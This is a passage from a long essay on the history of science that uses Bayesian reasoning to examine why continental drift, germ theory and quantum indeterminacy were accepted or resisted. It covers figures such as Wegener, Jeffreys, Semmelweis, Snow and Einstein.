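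The traces of ancient ice were harder to dispute. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered large parts of South America, southern Africa, India and Australia, some of which now lie in the tropics. Scratches on the bedrock show that the ice in South Africa flowed south, away from the equator, and some of it came from the north-east, where there is now only ocean. Meanwhile, tropical forests that later became coal were growing in Europe and North America. This pattern makes no sense with the continents in their present positions, but Wegener's map places the glaciated lands around the South Pole and the coalfields near the equator. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, this argument impressed even his critics.

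### Sunken land bridges

Geologists already had an explanation for the shared fossils. They thought land bridges, some as large as continents, had once joined the present continents and later sunk beneath the sea. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess thought they sank because the Earth shrank as it cooled, making parts of its crust collapse to form ocean basins. A sunken bridge explains why the same animals lived in Brazil and Africa, but not why the two coasts fit or why there was ice in India.

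The bridges also conflicted with isostasy, the principle that the crust floats on denser material below. Gravity measurements had shown that there is less mass than usual beneath mountains, which balances the extra mass above. Continents stand about five kilometres higher than the ocean floor because their rock is lighter, and a block of light rock cannot sink into heavier rock and stay there. In a 1911 letter to his future father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, Wegener argued that since the fossils required a former connection and a continent could not sink, people should consider that the two sides had moved apart. A bridge wide enough to join two continents would also displace so much water as it rose that the sea would flood the edges of the other continents. Ocean Science History's *The Origin of Oceans* (2016) points out that the rocks hold no record of such floods.

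Both theories therefore had trouble with physics, but land bridges had more. Isostasy meant that a wide land bridge could not sink. It did not rule out drift, though it supplied no force to cause it. It even made drift easier to imagine, because a continent can float only if the material underneath gives way. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, mentions Scandinavia, which has been rising since its ice sheet melted. The material below it must be flowing, so the open question was whether that material would also let a continent move sideways.

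### Jeffreys's calculation

Wegener suggested two forces. He called the first *Polflucht*, or flight from the poles. The Earth's rotation makes it bulge at the equator, and a floating continent's centre of mass is slightly higher than that of the material it displaces. Together these produce a small force towards the equator. The second was tidal drag. The Moon and the Sun pull on the Earth as it turns, and Wegener thought this might hold the continents back, so that they drifted west.

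*Radioactivity and Earth movements*, a 1931 paper by the British geologist Arthur Holmes, reports Jeffreys's finding that the flight-from-the-poles force amounts to at most about 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, roughly the pressure under five centimetres of water. Wegener himself printed an estimate in 1929 that put the force at no more than 1/800,000 of a continent's weight. Relative to weight, this equals the downhill pull on a block resting on a slope that drops little more than a millimetre per kilometre.

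The tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger to move continents as Wegener supposed, and it would then stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. Modern figures give a similar result. The tides lengthen the day by about one second in 50,000 years, so they remove about two parts in ten billion of the Earth's spin each year. At ten billion times that rate, the Earth would stop spinning within months.

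Jeffreys also objected that Wegener needed the ocean floor to be both weak and strong. Wegener explained the Andes as the crumpled front edge of a continent pushing west through the floor of the Pacific. But a floor strong enough to crumple a continent would surely stop one with so little force behind it. According to Linda Hall Library's *Harold Jeffreys* (2020), Jeffreys gave drift one paragraph in an appendix to his 1924 textbook, *The Earth*, and called it "impossible".

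### What the calculation left out

Jeffreys had shown that tides and rotation do not move continents. To conclude that nothing does, he also had to assume, wrongly, that no stronger force existed and that a moving continent must push through the ocean floor.

Holmes proposed a stronger force in a 1928 lecture and in the 1931 paper. Radioactive elements heat the mantle, the thick layer of rock between the Earth's crust and its core. Hot rock expands and rises, spreads out under the crust, cools and sinks. These convection currents would carry the continents along, while old ocean floor sank in front of them and new floor formed behind. Holmes argued that the Earth needed such a process to get rid of its heat. Even assuming that the mantle was only 1/700 as radioactive as basalt, a common volcanic rock, the heat produced over 200 million years could escape through the oceans only if new rock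 replaced a third of the ocean floor in that time. Geologists now accept convection as the cause, although they think sinking slabs of old sea floor provide most of the pull.

Geophysicists had objected that earthquake waves pass through the mantle as they would through a rigid solid. Holmes replied that a material can be rigid under the sudden strain of an earthquake and still yield to pressure applied over a very long time. Pitch, for example, shatters under a hammer, but a lump left on a shelf gradually spreads out.

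By Bayes' rule, the failure to find a strong enough force was strong evidence against drift only if people would almost certainly have found one had drift been real. In 1924 physicists had known about radioactivity for less than thirty years, and they knew little about the Earth's interior. Someone who thought that the cause of a real drift had an even chance of still being unknown should have treated the missing force as a Bayes factor of at most two against drift. The factor could have been up to a thousand for someone who put that chance at one in a thousand. Jeffreys, who also helped found modern Bayesian statistics, wrote as if the chance were very small.

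### The critics of the 1920s

Other critics objected to Wegener's geology and to his way of arguing. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes a 1922 review by the British geologist Philip Lake, who wrote that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". Lake complained that Wegener had made his map fit by reshaping the pieces, for example by turning Newfoundland about 30 degrees. The American geophysicist Harry Fielding Reid wrote the same year that science works by reasoning back from observations to their causes, "not by first guessing at the cause".

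In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York, and published the papers in 1928. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, reprints all the abstracts and long extracts. Krill openly sides with Wegener and guesses freely at the critics' motives, but the extracts show what the critics argued. Five of the fourteen contributors, including Wegener, leaned towards some form of drift. Most of the Americans opposed it.

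Some opponents misjudged what drift predicts. Bailey Willis of Stanford argued that forces able to tear two continents apart would have broken up their edges, so the close fit of the coasts was a sign that the continents had never separated. Charles Schuchert of Yale thought that if the continents had been one land, 50 to 75 per cent of the species in many of their marine fossil faunas should be identical, but he found only about 5 per cent. He also described a thick belt of sediments in Brazil that seemed to have no continuation in Africa, and called this "a crushing blow" to Wegener, but geologists later found the continuation.

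Schuchert's colleague Chester Longwell made a better argument by showing that Australia fits quite neatly into the Arabian Sea. Nobody believes it was ever there, so coastlines can match by chance. This weakened the evidence from matching coastlines but not the evidence from matching rocks, because Australia's geology does not match that of the lands around the Arabian Sea.

In *American Intransigence* (1995), Newman disputes the view, often repeated by historians, that the symposium turned American geologists against Wegener. He notes that Americans had discussed drift extensively before 1926. He also does not think the symposium papers were strong enough to justify rejecting every form of drift.

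The critics did find real mistakes. Wegener thought that Greenland had separated from Europe only in the Quaternary, the last two million years or so, but the separation happened around 50 million years ago. In later editions he supported his date by counting the published views of twenty specialists as votes on when each land bridge had sunk. This method gave reasonable dates for the South Atlantic but not for the North. When British geologists debated the theory at Hull in 1922, they agreed on little except that the North Atlantic could not be so young.

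Such a recent separation required fast movement. In 1912 Wegener predicted that Greenland and Europe were moving apart by about two metres a year, roughly a hundred times too fast. He hoped that measurements of longitude would confirm the movement, but an international campaign between 1925 and 1933 detected none. At the actual rate of about two centimetres a year, the continents would have moved only about 16 centimetres in that time, too little for astronomers to detect. The result was some evidence against such fast movement but almost none against drift itself, though people who knew only Wegener's version of drift could easily take it as evidence against both.

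### Why geologists rejected drift

In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Oreskes calls the textbook explanation, that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, false. Geologists debated several mechanisms in detail, and many thought Holmes had found the right one, but American geologists still opposed the theory and even called it "unscientific". Oreskes attributes their opposition to what they already believed about their science. They had learned to weigh several hypotheses against observations, and Wegener seemed to have started from his conclusion. They had also predicted the strength of gravity across the United States very accurately with John Henry Pratt's model of isostasy, in which the crust varies in density but reaches the same depth everywhere. Drift conflicted with this model because it would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in some places than in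 others. Finally, they used the present as a guide to the past, and inferred a region's ancient climate from the kinds of animals that lived there. If continents had moved, changes in ocean and climate patterns could make that inference unreliable.

The symposium papers support her only in part. The symposium's organiser, the Dutch geologist Willem van der Gracht, favoured drift but named the lack of an adequate mechanism as the most serious objection to it. Holmes had not yet published his theory of convection. The missing mechanism evidently did matter in 1926, but it cannot have been the whole reason geologists rejected drift. Van der Gracht reminded his audience that they had accepted huge sideways movements of rock in the Alps before anyone could explain them. Geologists also tolerated a rival theory with no better mechanism. In 1933 Schuchert and Willis replaced the wide land bridges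 with narrow ones, similar to the isthmus of Panama, that had supposedly risen and then sunk again. Oreskes points out that the only evidence for these was the fossils they were meant to explain, yet the idea was popular. Longwell acknowledged the double standard: "we insist on testing this hypothesis with exceptional severity". He said this was because accepting drift would mean giving up theories that geologists had held for a very long time.

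Henry Frankel, whose four-volume history *The Continental Drift Controversy* appeared in 2012, puts more weight on where geologists worked. Those in the southern continents saw the matching rocks and glacial deposits for themselves, and those in the Alps already knew that rocks had moved sideways by hundreds of kilometres. The fit was less obvious around the North Atlantic, where Wegener had also made his worst mistake about dates. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists did research in the Southern Hemisphere. If this is right, geologists could have started with similar priors and disagreed because they had seen different evidence. Frankel's explanation also covers Lake and Jeffreys, whose opposition can hardly have come from American ideas about method. It has exceptions, though, since most speakers at a South African meeting in 1923 suspended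 judgement, while Reginald Daly of Harvard defended drift.

The two explanations can both be true, since a geologist who has seen little of the evidence will rely more on general principles. Editors also affected what evidence people saw. In 1927 Holmes offered a paper on convection to the *American Journal of Science*, but Schuchert, an editor there, rejected it. The full version came out four years later in the transactions of a Glasgow society. Krill says most North American geologists never saw it, although Oreskes says Holmes's papers were widely read.

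### Magnetism and the sea floor

The evidence that changed geologists' minds came from magnetism. When lava cools, magnetic grains in it line up with the Earth's magnetic field. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, and at a latitude L it dips at an angle I, where

tan I = 2 tan L

A lava flow whose magnetism dips at 49 degrees formed near latitude 30, wherever it lies today. In the 1950s, British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found that old rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles. Geophysicists could not tell from one continent's rocks whether the continent or the pole had moved, and many at first favored a wandering pole. But if only the pole had moved, rocks on every continent should record the same path for the pole. By the late 1950s, comparisons with rocks from India and Australia suggested that the paths differed and that the continents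 had moved relative to one another.

The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of convection and proposed that new sea floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges, long chains of underwater mountains, and moves away on both sides. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge worked out how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so that a compass needle would point south. If sea floor keeps forming at a ridge, it should record the reversals as magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge, with the same pattern on each side. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

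In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published magnetic profiles recorded aboard the research ship *Eltanin* across a ridge in the South Pacific. The magnetic stripes on one side of the ridge were almost a mirror image of those on the other, and their widths fitted the dates of reversals of the Earth's magnetic field that other scientists had obtained from lavas on land. There was no reason to expect either result if the sea floor was fixed. If each of ten stripes had an even chance of matching its partner on a fixed sea floor, ten matches would favor a spreading sea floor by a Bayes factor of about a thousand.

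Within two years, geophysicists had combined drift and sea-floor spreading into plate tectonics. In this theory the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates, which move a few centimetres a year and carry both continents and ocean floor. Continents therefore don't have to plough through the ocean floor, so Jeffreys's objection about its strength does not apply.

Much of the magnetic data came from surveys that the US Office of Naval Research had supported for military purposes, so collecting it did not require anyone to think drift was worth testing. If the surveys had depended on geologists' opinion of Wegener, they might have come much later.

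### Intuition or professional judgement?

Of the six ways a judgement of plausibility can do damage, misjudged predictions probably mattered most here. Critics thought that if continents had drifted, the force responsible would be known, the coastlines would be ragged, and the separated continents would have a large share of identical species. Because of these mistakes, they treated weak evidence against drift as strong evidence. Plate tectonics was also an unconceived alternative. Holmes came close to it, but in 1924 nobody had worked out a theory in which the sea floor and continents move together. Critics who had refuted Wegener's idea that continents plough through the sea floor believed they had shown that continents don't move at all.

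The low prior also discouraged research. According to Krill, few geophysicists looked for a better force to explain drift, because geologists had told them that Wegener's evidence was worthless, while the geologists rejected the evidence because geophysicists knew of no force that could move continents. Doubt can also lead a scientist to discount new results. In 1959 Jeffreys dismissed the magnetic studies as full of error, and Linda Hall Library reports that he hardly revised his textbook's discussion of drift for the 1970 edition. Most of his colleagues accepted drift soon after 1966, so few of them can have given it a prior of zero.

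The resistance came mainly from professional judgement. The feeling that solid ground is fixed may have had some influence, but the published objections rested on calculations of force, gravity surveys, counts of fossil species and rules of scientific method. People without training in geology did not have these objections, and the fit of the coasts on a map gave them a reason to believe the theory. Longwell warned that gazing at the map could have "the effect of hypnotizing the student", and another speaker at the symposium, Rollin Chamberlin of Chicago, attributed part of the theory's success to how easily laymen grasped it. Their suspicion of the map was reasonable, as the chance fit between Australia and the Arabian Sea shows, but here the first impression was correct. Arthur Mourant recalls in *A Geological Near-Miss* that he believed the theory as soon as he heard of it in 1923. He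 knew that nobody could explain how the continents had moved, but he did not think two coasts could match so closely by chance.

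## Germ theory and unseen causes of disease

People could smell sewage but could not see bacteria, so first impressions favoured the false theory that foul air caused infectious disease. For much of the nineteenth century, most of the medical profession believed it too. In the dispute over continental drift, by contrast, a layman's first impression of the map favoured the true theory.

### Bad air

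The bad-air, or miasma, theory held that vapours from decaying plant and animal matter made people ill. Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues (1998) explain in *A Rivalry of Foulness* that, according to the theory, the same air might cause cholera, typhoid, typhus or ordinary diarrhoea, depending on the conditions. By the 1840s leading English reformers had a more elaborate version, probably influenced by the German chemist Justus von Liebig. They supposed that a "ferment" spread through the atmosphere during an epidemic and turned local filth into poison, much as yeast turns sugar into alcohol. Liebig denied that even yeast was alive, so this version didn't involve a living cause either.

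Miasma theory matched everyday experience. Rotten meat smells bad and can make people ill. The worst-smelling parts of a city tended to have the most cholera, because sewage both smells and carries the disease. The reformer Edwin Chadwick told a parliamentary committee in 1846 that all smell is disease. During the cholera outbreak of September 1854, government doctors inspected some 800 houses around Golden Square in Soho and listed every uncovered cesspool and untrapped drain. At 40 Broad Street, where five people had caught cholera, they noted bad smells from a nearby water closet.

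People could not detect germs with their senses, and even a microscope could mislead them. The microscopist Arthur Hassall found few tiny creatures in water from the Broad Street pump, although that water had probably just killed several hundred people. He found that the water of the Southwark and Vauxhall company, which supplied much of south London, was full of them.

Cleaning up cities also seemed to confirm miasma theory. Munich had very few sewers in the 1850s and suffered repeated epidemics. According to LMU's *The father of hygiene*, these ended with a huge clean-up led by the chemist Max von Pettenkofer. This was good evidence that filth matters, but not that it acts through the air. Sewers remove smells but can also keep excrement out of wells, so both theories predicted fewer deaths.

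The wrong theory could also do harm. House drains removed the smell but often emptied into rivers that people drank from. Simon's official 1856 study, *Report on the Last Two Cholera-Epidemics of London*, found that Southwark and Vauxhall's water had become worse since the 1848-49 epidemic, partly because London had more drains.

### Two clinics in Vienna

Childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth, killed many women in nineteenth-century hospitals. The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics that admitted patients on alternate days, except that the first clinic admitted them for two days in a row each weekend. From late 1840, medical students trained only in the first clinic and midwives only in the second. Semmelweis reported the deaths in each clinic in his 1861 book, *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*.

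| Period | First clinic (doctors) | Second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841-46 | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847, chlorine washing from May | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848, chlorine washing all year | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

*The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) describes the assignment of women to clinics as almost a randomised trial, since it depended mainly on the day they arrived.

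In March 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant doctor in the first clinic, learned that his colleague Jakob Kolletschka had died after a student pricked Kolletschka's finger with a knife during an autopsy. The autopsy on Kolletschka showed the same inflammations that Semmelweis had seen in women who died of childbed fever. Doctors and students came from the autopsy room to examine women in labour, while midwives had much less contact with corpses. Semmelweis concluded that particles from corpses stayed on the doctors' hands, even after they had washed with soap, and entered the women's blood. In May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

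Older evidence fitted this explanation. About 1 per cent of mothers died in the decades before the hospital began to teach anatomy on corpses, and the rate passed 7 per cent in 1823, soon after this teaching began. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) also reports that the authorities once made the two clinics exchange wards, and that the deaths moved with the first clinic to its new rooms. If bad air in the old rooms had been the cause, the deaths should have stayed there.

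The most common objection was that childbed fever rises and falls on its own. In April 1849 Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who had visited the clinic, published its death rates up to 1848. A Paris medical journal replied that the fall in deaths might come from the "capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics". Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, thought the same, and Kadar and Croft believe this was the main reason Semmelweis's hypothesis was rejected in Europe.

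The objection was fair for the 1847 results. In January, February and March of that year, before anyone washed in chlorine, the first clinic's death rate was already below 4 per cent, and over the last seven months it averaged 3 per cent. The second clinic's rate also fell by almost two-thirds between 1846 and 1847. Semmelweis's ally Ferdinand von Hebra made matters worse in December 1847 by using only April and May, when the death rate had been terrible, for comparison. This made washing appear to have cut the rate from 18 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

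The results for 1848 were much harder to explain as chance. In the six years to 1846, the first clinic's death rate had never gone below 6.8 per cent. At its average rate for those years, about 350 women would have died in 1848 instead of 45. Semmelweis's theory may also explain why the death rate was low in early 1847. He was away from the clinic that winter, and deaths rose again after he came back in March. He later wrote that few obstetricians had examined as many corpses as he had.

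Other critics could not see how the disease would work. Professor Levy of Copenhagen thought that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill anyone. This was a reasonable objection to Semmelweis's theory, because a trace of ordinary poison usually does little harm, and Semmelweis did not propose that the matter was alive and could multiply in the body. The American obstetrician Charles Meigs, whom *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* quotes, asked why a contagion would kill only women around childbirth. Kolletschka's death offered an answer, since it suggested that the poison had to enter through a wound.

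Carl Braun, who took over Semmelweis's post in 1849, thought that childbed fever had many causes. Sinclair (1909), in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*, lists miasma, chills, emotional shocks and decomposed animal matter among them. Braun could therefore accept that dirty hands caused some cases and still reject Semmelweis's theory that every case had the same necessary cause. According to *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory*, none of the first people to respond to Semmelweis accepted that claim, not even his supporters.

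Semmelweis blamed decaying organic matter, not germs as the popular legend has it, and he kept part of the bad-air theory. In November 1847 a woman with a diseased, discharging knee came into the clinic, and nearly all the other patients in her room died. He decided that the air had carried the matter from her knee. He did not give a public account of his theory until May 1850, and his book came out eleven years after that. The legend also says that doctors refused to wash their hands, but Lynøe and colleagues point out that many who rejected his theory adopted chlorine washing anyway. Tulodziecki, in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, denies that he was an especially good reasoner, though Kadar and Croft say that she gets the history of his theory wrong.

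### Two water companies in London

The London physician John Snow had a theory that could have answered Levy. He argued from 1849 that people catch cholera by swallowing something, most likely alive, from the discharges of earlier patients, and that it multiplies inside them before they fall ill. Because the disease attacks the gut, he thought the cause must enter through the mouth rather than the lungs.

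Snow was able to test this in South London, where water companies had once competed street by street. He noted in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* that a house often had a different supplier from the houses on either side. Southwark and Vauxhall took its water from the Thames at Battersea, where the river carried London's sewage. The Lambeth company had recently moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton. Snow and an assistant traced the water supply of houses where people had died of cholera. In the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, they counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 37 per 10,000 among Lambeth's.

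The official inquiry of 1855 nevertheless favoured bad air as the explanation for cholera. Its members were five eminent medical men, including John Simon, later medical officer of the government's Board of Health. They rejected Snow's claim that the Broad Street pump had caused the Soho outbreak, because they saw no proof that anything from cholera patients had got into the well. They also found no sufficient evidence that people who drank from it had suffered more than their neighbours. They attributed the pattern of cholera across London "less to the water than to the air", partly because high ground had less cholera, which they explained by foul vapour from the Thames staying low. The south London figures they had asked for were not ready in time.

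A parish committee that included Snow investigated the pump more successfully, finding that the cesspool of 40 Broad Street lay inches from the well's decayed lining. A baby in the house had died of an illness recorded as diarrhoea that was probably cholera, and someone had rinsed its nappies over the cesspool.

Hassall came close to finding the cause of cholera. He saw huge numbers of bacteria, which he called vibriones, in every sample of cholera patients' evacuations, but he thought they flourished there because of the disease. That same year in Florence, Filippo Pacini also saw the bacteria and concluded that they caused the disease.

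### What the water evidence could prove

Simon published the missing figures in 1856, with a cleaner comparison than Snow's. In 45 streets where both companies had pipes, each company supplied 1,517 houses. Cholera killed 164 people in the Southwark and Vauxhall houses and 57 in the Lambeth houses.

Suppose first that the choice of company makes no difference. Each death then has an even chance of occurring in either group. Now suppose that Southwark and Vauxhall's water trebles the risk of dying, which is close to what Simon found for the whole area. Each death then has a three-in-four chance of occurring in one of its houses. A death there is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as probable if the water matters, while a death in a Lambeth house is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as probable. Multiplying over all 221 deaths gives

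Bayes factor = 1.5¹⁶⁴ × 0.5⁵⁷ ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

This would take a sceptic from a million to one against dirty water as the cause to about half a million to one in favour. But the calculation treats the deaths as independent, and cholera often killed several people in one house. If the 221 deaths provide only as much evidence as a third that number of independent deaths, the Bayes factor drops to about 8,000, and the same sceptic ends at about 125 to one against.

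Even the larger figure only counts against the idea that the water made no difference. A defender of bad air could accept that the water mattered. If a ferment makes poison from filth, it can do so in a water tank as easily as in the air, and people with dirtier water should die more often. Simon drew this conclusion from his own figures, writing that foul water and foul air "equally may breed and convey the poison". His theory and Snow's predicted much the same deaths, so the figures could hardly favour one over the other. Jaynes faced a similar problem with Mrs Stewart's card guesses, which telepathy and deception explained equally well.

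Only cases with filth but no cholera, or cholera without local filth, could distinguish the two theories. Snow held that sewage spreads cholera only if it contains something from a cholera patient, while Simon held that any rotting matter could help produce the disease. Simon discussed a case of filth without cholera but misread it. He was reluctant to blame the Broad Street pump because shallow wells all over London were just as foul. This is hard to explain if foulness is what matters, but it is what Snow would expect if a cholera patient's evacuations had entered only one well.

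Snow deliberately looked for such cases. A Board of Health inspector told him about a widow who died of cholera in Hampstead, where no one else had the disease, after drinking water brought from Broad Street. Workers at a brewery near the pump drank other water and escaped it.

John Sutherland, the Board's chief inspector, thought the dispute had little practical value, since both sides wanted clean water. Paneth and colleagues disagree. Officials spent a great deal on spreading lime in the streets of Soho to counteract vapours. They also made no provision for isolating patients, because they did not believe cholera passed between people.

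### Pasteur, Koch and Pettenkofer

Around 1860 the French chemist Louis Pasteur showed that living microbes cause fermentation, contrary to what Liebig had taught. This undermined the reformers' comparison of epidemics to a lifeless ferment, and suggested that the agent of cholera might be alive too. In 1879 Pasteur described chains of bacteria in women with childbed fever. In Germany, Robert Koch traced anthrax to one bacterium in 1876 and tuberculosis to another in 1882. Shapin writes in *Sick City* that Koch identified the role of the cholera bacterium in 1883.

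Koch's methods let scientists grow a suspected germ by itself and test what it did, but they did not persuade everyone. In 1886 a British committee published an official refutation of his theory of cholera. Britain controlled much of the world's shipping and often opposed quarantines, which were easier to justify if cholera was contagious.

Pettenkofer accepted that a germ was involved in cholera, but not that it was enough to cause the disease. CHISE's *Max Joseph von Pettenkofer* describes his view that organic matter fermenting in the soil released the germ into the air, which then infected the most susceptible people. Cabinet's *Ingestion / The X Factor* explains that on 7 October 1892, aged 73, he swallowed a pure culture of cholera bacteria to show that germs alone do not cause disease. Cholera had killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg in the previous two months, according to Mendelsohn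 in *Medicine and the Making of Bodily Inequality in Twentieth-Century Europe*. Pettenkofer had only a bout of diarrhoea, and even Koch found the result puzzling.

Many people infected with the bacteria have mild symptoms or none, so Pettenkofer's experiment refutes only the theory that everyone who swallows them becomes gravely ill. If half of infected people escape serious illness, his own escape favours his theory by a Bayes factor of at most two, and his diarrhoea lowers that figure. He was right that people differ in how badly the bacteria affect them, but this does not mean that the bacteria need the soil to cause disease.

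Hamburg itself provided a much better test. Its residents drank unfiltered water from the Elbe. Neighbouring Altona took its water from downstream of Hamburg's sewers, but filtered it through sand and had far fewer deaths. The air and soil were much the same on both sides of the boundary, so neither could easily explain the difference.

Misjudged predictions again seem the most important of the six ways a judgement of plausibility can do damage. Levy assumed that a trace of matter must be harmless, Simon counted the other foul wells as evidence against Snow, and Pettenkofer expected too much from one drink of cholera bacteria. Doubt about the evidence also mattered in Vienna, where critics could attribute the fall in deaths to chance. Few of these people can have given contagion a prior of zero, since it was an old idea. A living cause of childbed fever was closer to an unconceived alternative,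 because even Semmelweis did not consider it.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

A century later, gastroenterologists believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers and that nothing could live in the stomach's acid. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in samples from patients' stomachs. He and the physician Barry Marshall managed to grow the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, after accidentally leaving cultures in the incubator over a holiday weekend. It survives by producing ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it.

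Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, tells the usual story, in which the medical elite were wrong and "didn't want to hear otherwise". Marshall developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, after drinking a culture in 1984, not an ulcer, so the title repeats a common mistake. His colleagues did resist his ideas. Walter Peterson, a gastroenterologist and then a sceptic, told Good Morning America that Marshall had seemed like "a zealot".

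The American physician Kimball Atwood rejected the usual story in a 2004 article for *Skeptical Inquirer*, arguing that the profession accepted the bacterial theory about as fast as the evidence allowed. Other laboratories soon found the same bacteria, but this did not prove that the bacteria caused ulcers. Many healthy people carry them, and some drugs healed ulcers while leaving the inflammation as bad as before. The decisive evidence came from trials in which ulcers returned much less often once antibiotics had cleared the infection. Doctors first had to find drugs that could clear it, then wait to see whether the ulcers came back. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, ten years after Marshall and Warren's main paper, whereas geologists took about fifty years to accept continental drift.

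Atwood's argument is convincing for the years after the discovery, but it does not explain why the discovery came so late. In the 1970s two British researchers, Steer and Colin-Jones, photographed the bacteria and found them in 80 per cent of their gastric ulcer specimens, but could not grow them. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis had treated ulcer patients with antibiotics since the late 1950s. He never ran a controlled trial, and nobody else tested his treatment in one because hardly anyone else thought that an infection could cause ulcers.

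## Quantum indeterminacy and the assumption of definite values

Geologists took about fifty years to accept continental drift. Physicists adopted quantum mechanics within about three years of its appearance in 1925, although it is more counterintuitive. On the usual reading of the theory, the outcomes of some events are undetermined until they happen. Einstein never accepted this, and nobody has yet shown that he was wrong. He also held a more specific intuition, that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and nothing done in one place has an immediate effect somewhere else, and experiments have refuted that combination.

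### Born's rule

Early in 1926 the Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger published an equation that describes an electron as a wave. Under this equation, the wave at one moment determines the wave at every later moment, with no element of chance. When an electron hits an atom, its wave spreads out in all directions, but a detector always finds a whole electron in one place.

The German physicist Max Born proposed that June that the wave gives only the probability of each outcome. In the main text of *On the quantum mechanics of collision processes* (Born, 1926), the probability depends on the size of the wave in each direction, and a footnote corrects this to the square of the size. In its modern form, Born's rule applies to any state that combines several possible outcomes, each with a coefficient c:

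P(outcome n) = |cₙ|²

If two outcomes have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, their probabilities are 36 and 64 per cent. A longer paper, *Quantum mechanics of collision processes* (Born, 1926), followed in July. In it, Born explained that particles move according to probabilities, while the probabilities themselves change in a fully determined way. He took the idea partly from Einstein, who had suggested that a "ghost field" might guide particles of light by setting the probability of each path.

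Born knew of no property of an atom that determines how a particular collision turns out, and he asked whether physicists should hope to find one. He wrote, "I myself tend to abandon determinism in the atomic world," but did not claim to have proved that nature is indeterministic. His rule was narrower than the one in today's textbooks. According to *The Born rule* (Neumaier, 2025), it gave the probability that a particle or atom ends up in a certain state, whether or not anyone measures it. Wolfgang Pauli soon extended it to positions, and the version about measurement results came later.

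### Einstein's objections

Einstein disliked fundamental chance before quantum mechanics existed. In an April 1924 letter, which Physics Today printed as *Albert Einstein to Hedi and Max Born* (2005), he wrote that he would rather be a croupier than a physicist if atomic events were truly random. The first version of quantum mechanics, Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics of 1925, replaced pictures of moving electrons with tables of numbers. *Introduction to Volume 15 of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* (2018) records that Einstein admired the intellect behind it but wrote that "my instinct still balks".

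Einstein's best-known objection to quantum mechanics comes from a letter of 4 December 1926, *Albert Einstein to Max Born*. He granted that the theory was impressive, but he felt instinctively that it was "not yet the real thing". He thought it brought physicists no closer to the secret of the "Old One", who "is not playing at dice". Born took this as "a hard blow", according to Bolles (2004), in *Einstein Defiant*. The letter mostly reports how implausible the theory felt to Einstein and gives hardly any argument. In February 1927 he told the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz, in a letter in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, that the theory had "much practical success" but could not describe the real process.

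Nine years later, Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen (1935) gave an argument in *Can Quantum-Mechanical Description of Physical Reality Be Considered Complete?*. They began with the criterion that if someone can predict a quantity with certainty, without disturbing the object in any way, then that quantity corresponds to something real. They then imagined two particles that interact and fly apart, in a state where their momenta cancel exactly and the distance between them is known. An experimenter can measure either the momentum or the position of the first particle and use the result to predict the same quantity for the second.

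Neither measurement disturbs the second particle, which may be far away by then. The second particle must therefore have had both a position and a momentum all along. But no wave function, the mathematical description of Schrödinger's wave, gives a particle exact values for both. The three physicists concluded that the quantum description is incomplete, and said they believed a complete one was possible.

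They also anticipated that someone might insist two quantities are real at the same time only if both can be measured or predicted at the same time. On that view, whether the second particle had a position would depend on what an experimenter chose to do to the first, and they thought no reasonable definition of reality could permit this.

The intuition behind the argument combines two assumptions. One is that particles have definite values before anyone measures them. The other is locality, meaning that an action in one place cannot instantly affect a distant object. Both hold for a pair of gloves. If someone posts one glove to Paris and the other to London, a person who unpacks a left glove in Paris knows immediately that the glove in London is a right one. Nothing travels between the cities, because the gloves were left and right from the start. In the 1935 argument, definite values follow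 from locality. If measuring the first particle did not affect the second, the second must already have had the value that the measurement reveals.

### Why definite values imply a limit of 2

In 1964 the CERN physicist John Bell proved that no explanation like the one for the gloves can account for all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Experimenters mostly use the CHSH version of his result, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969.

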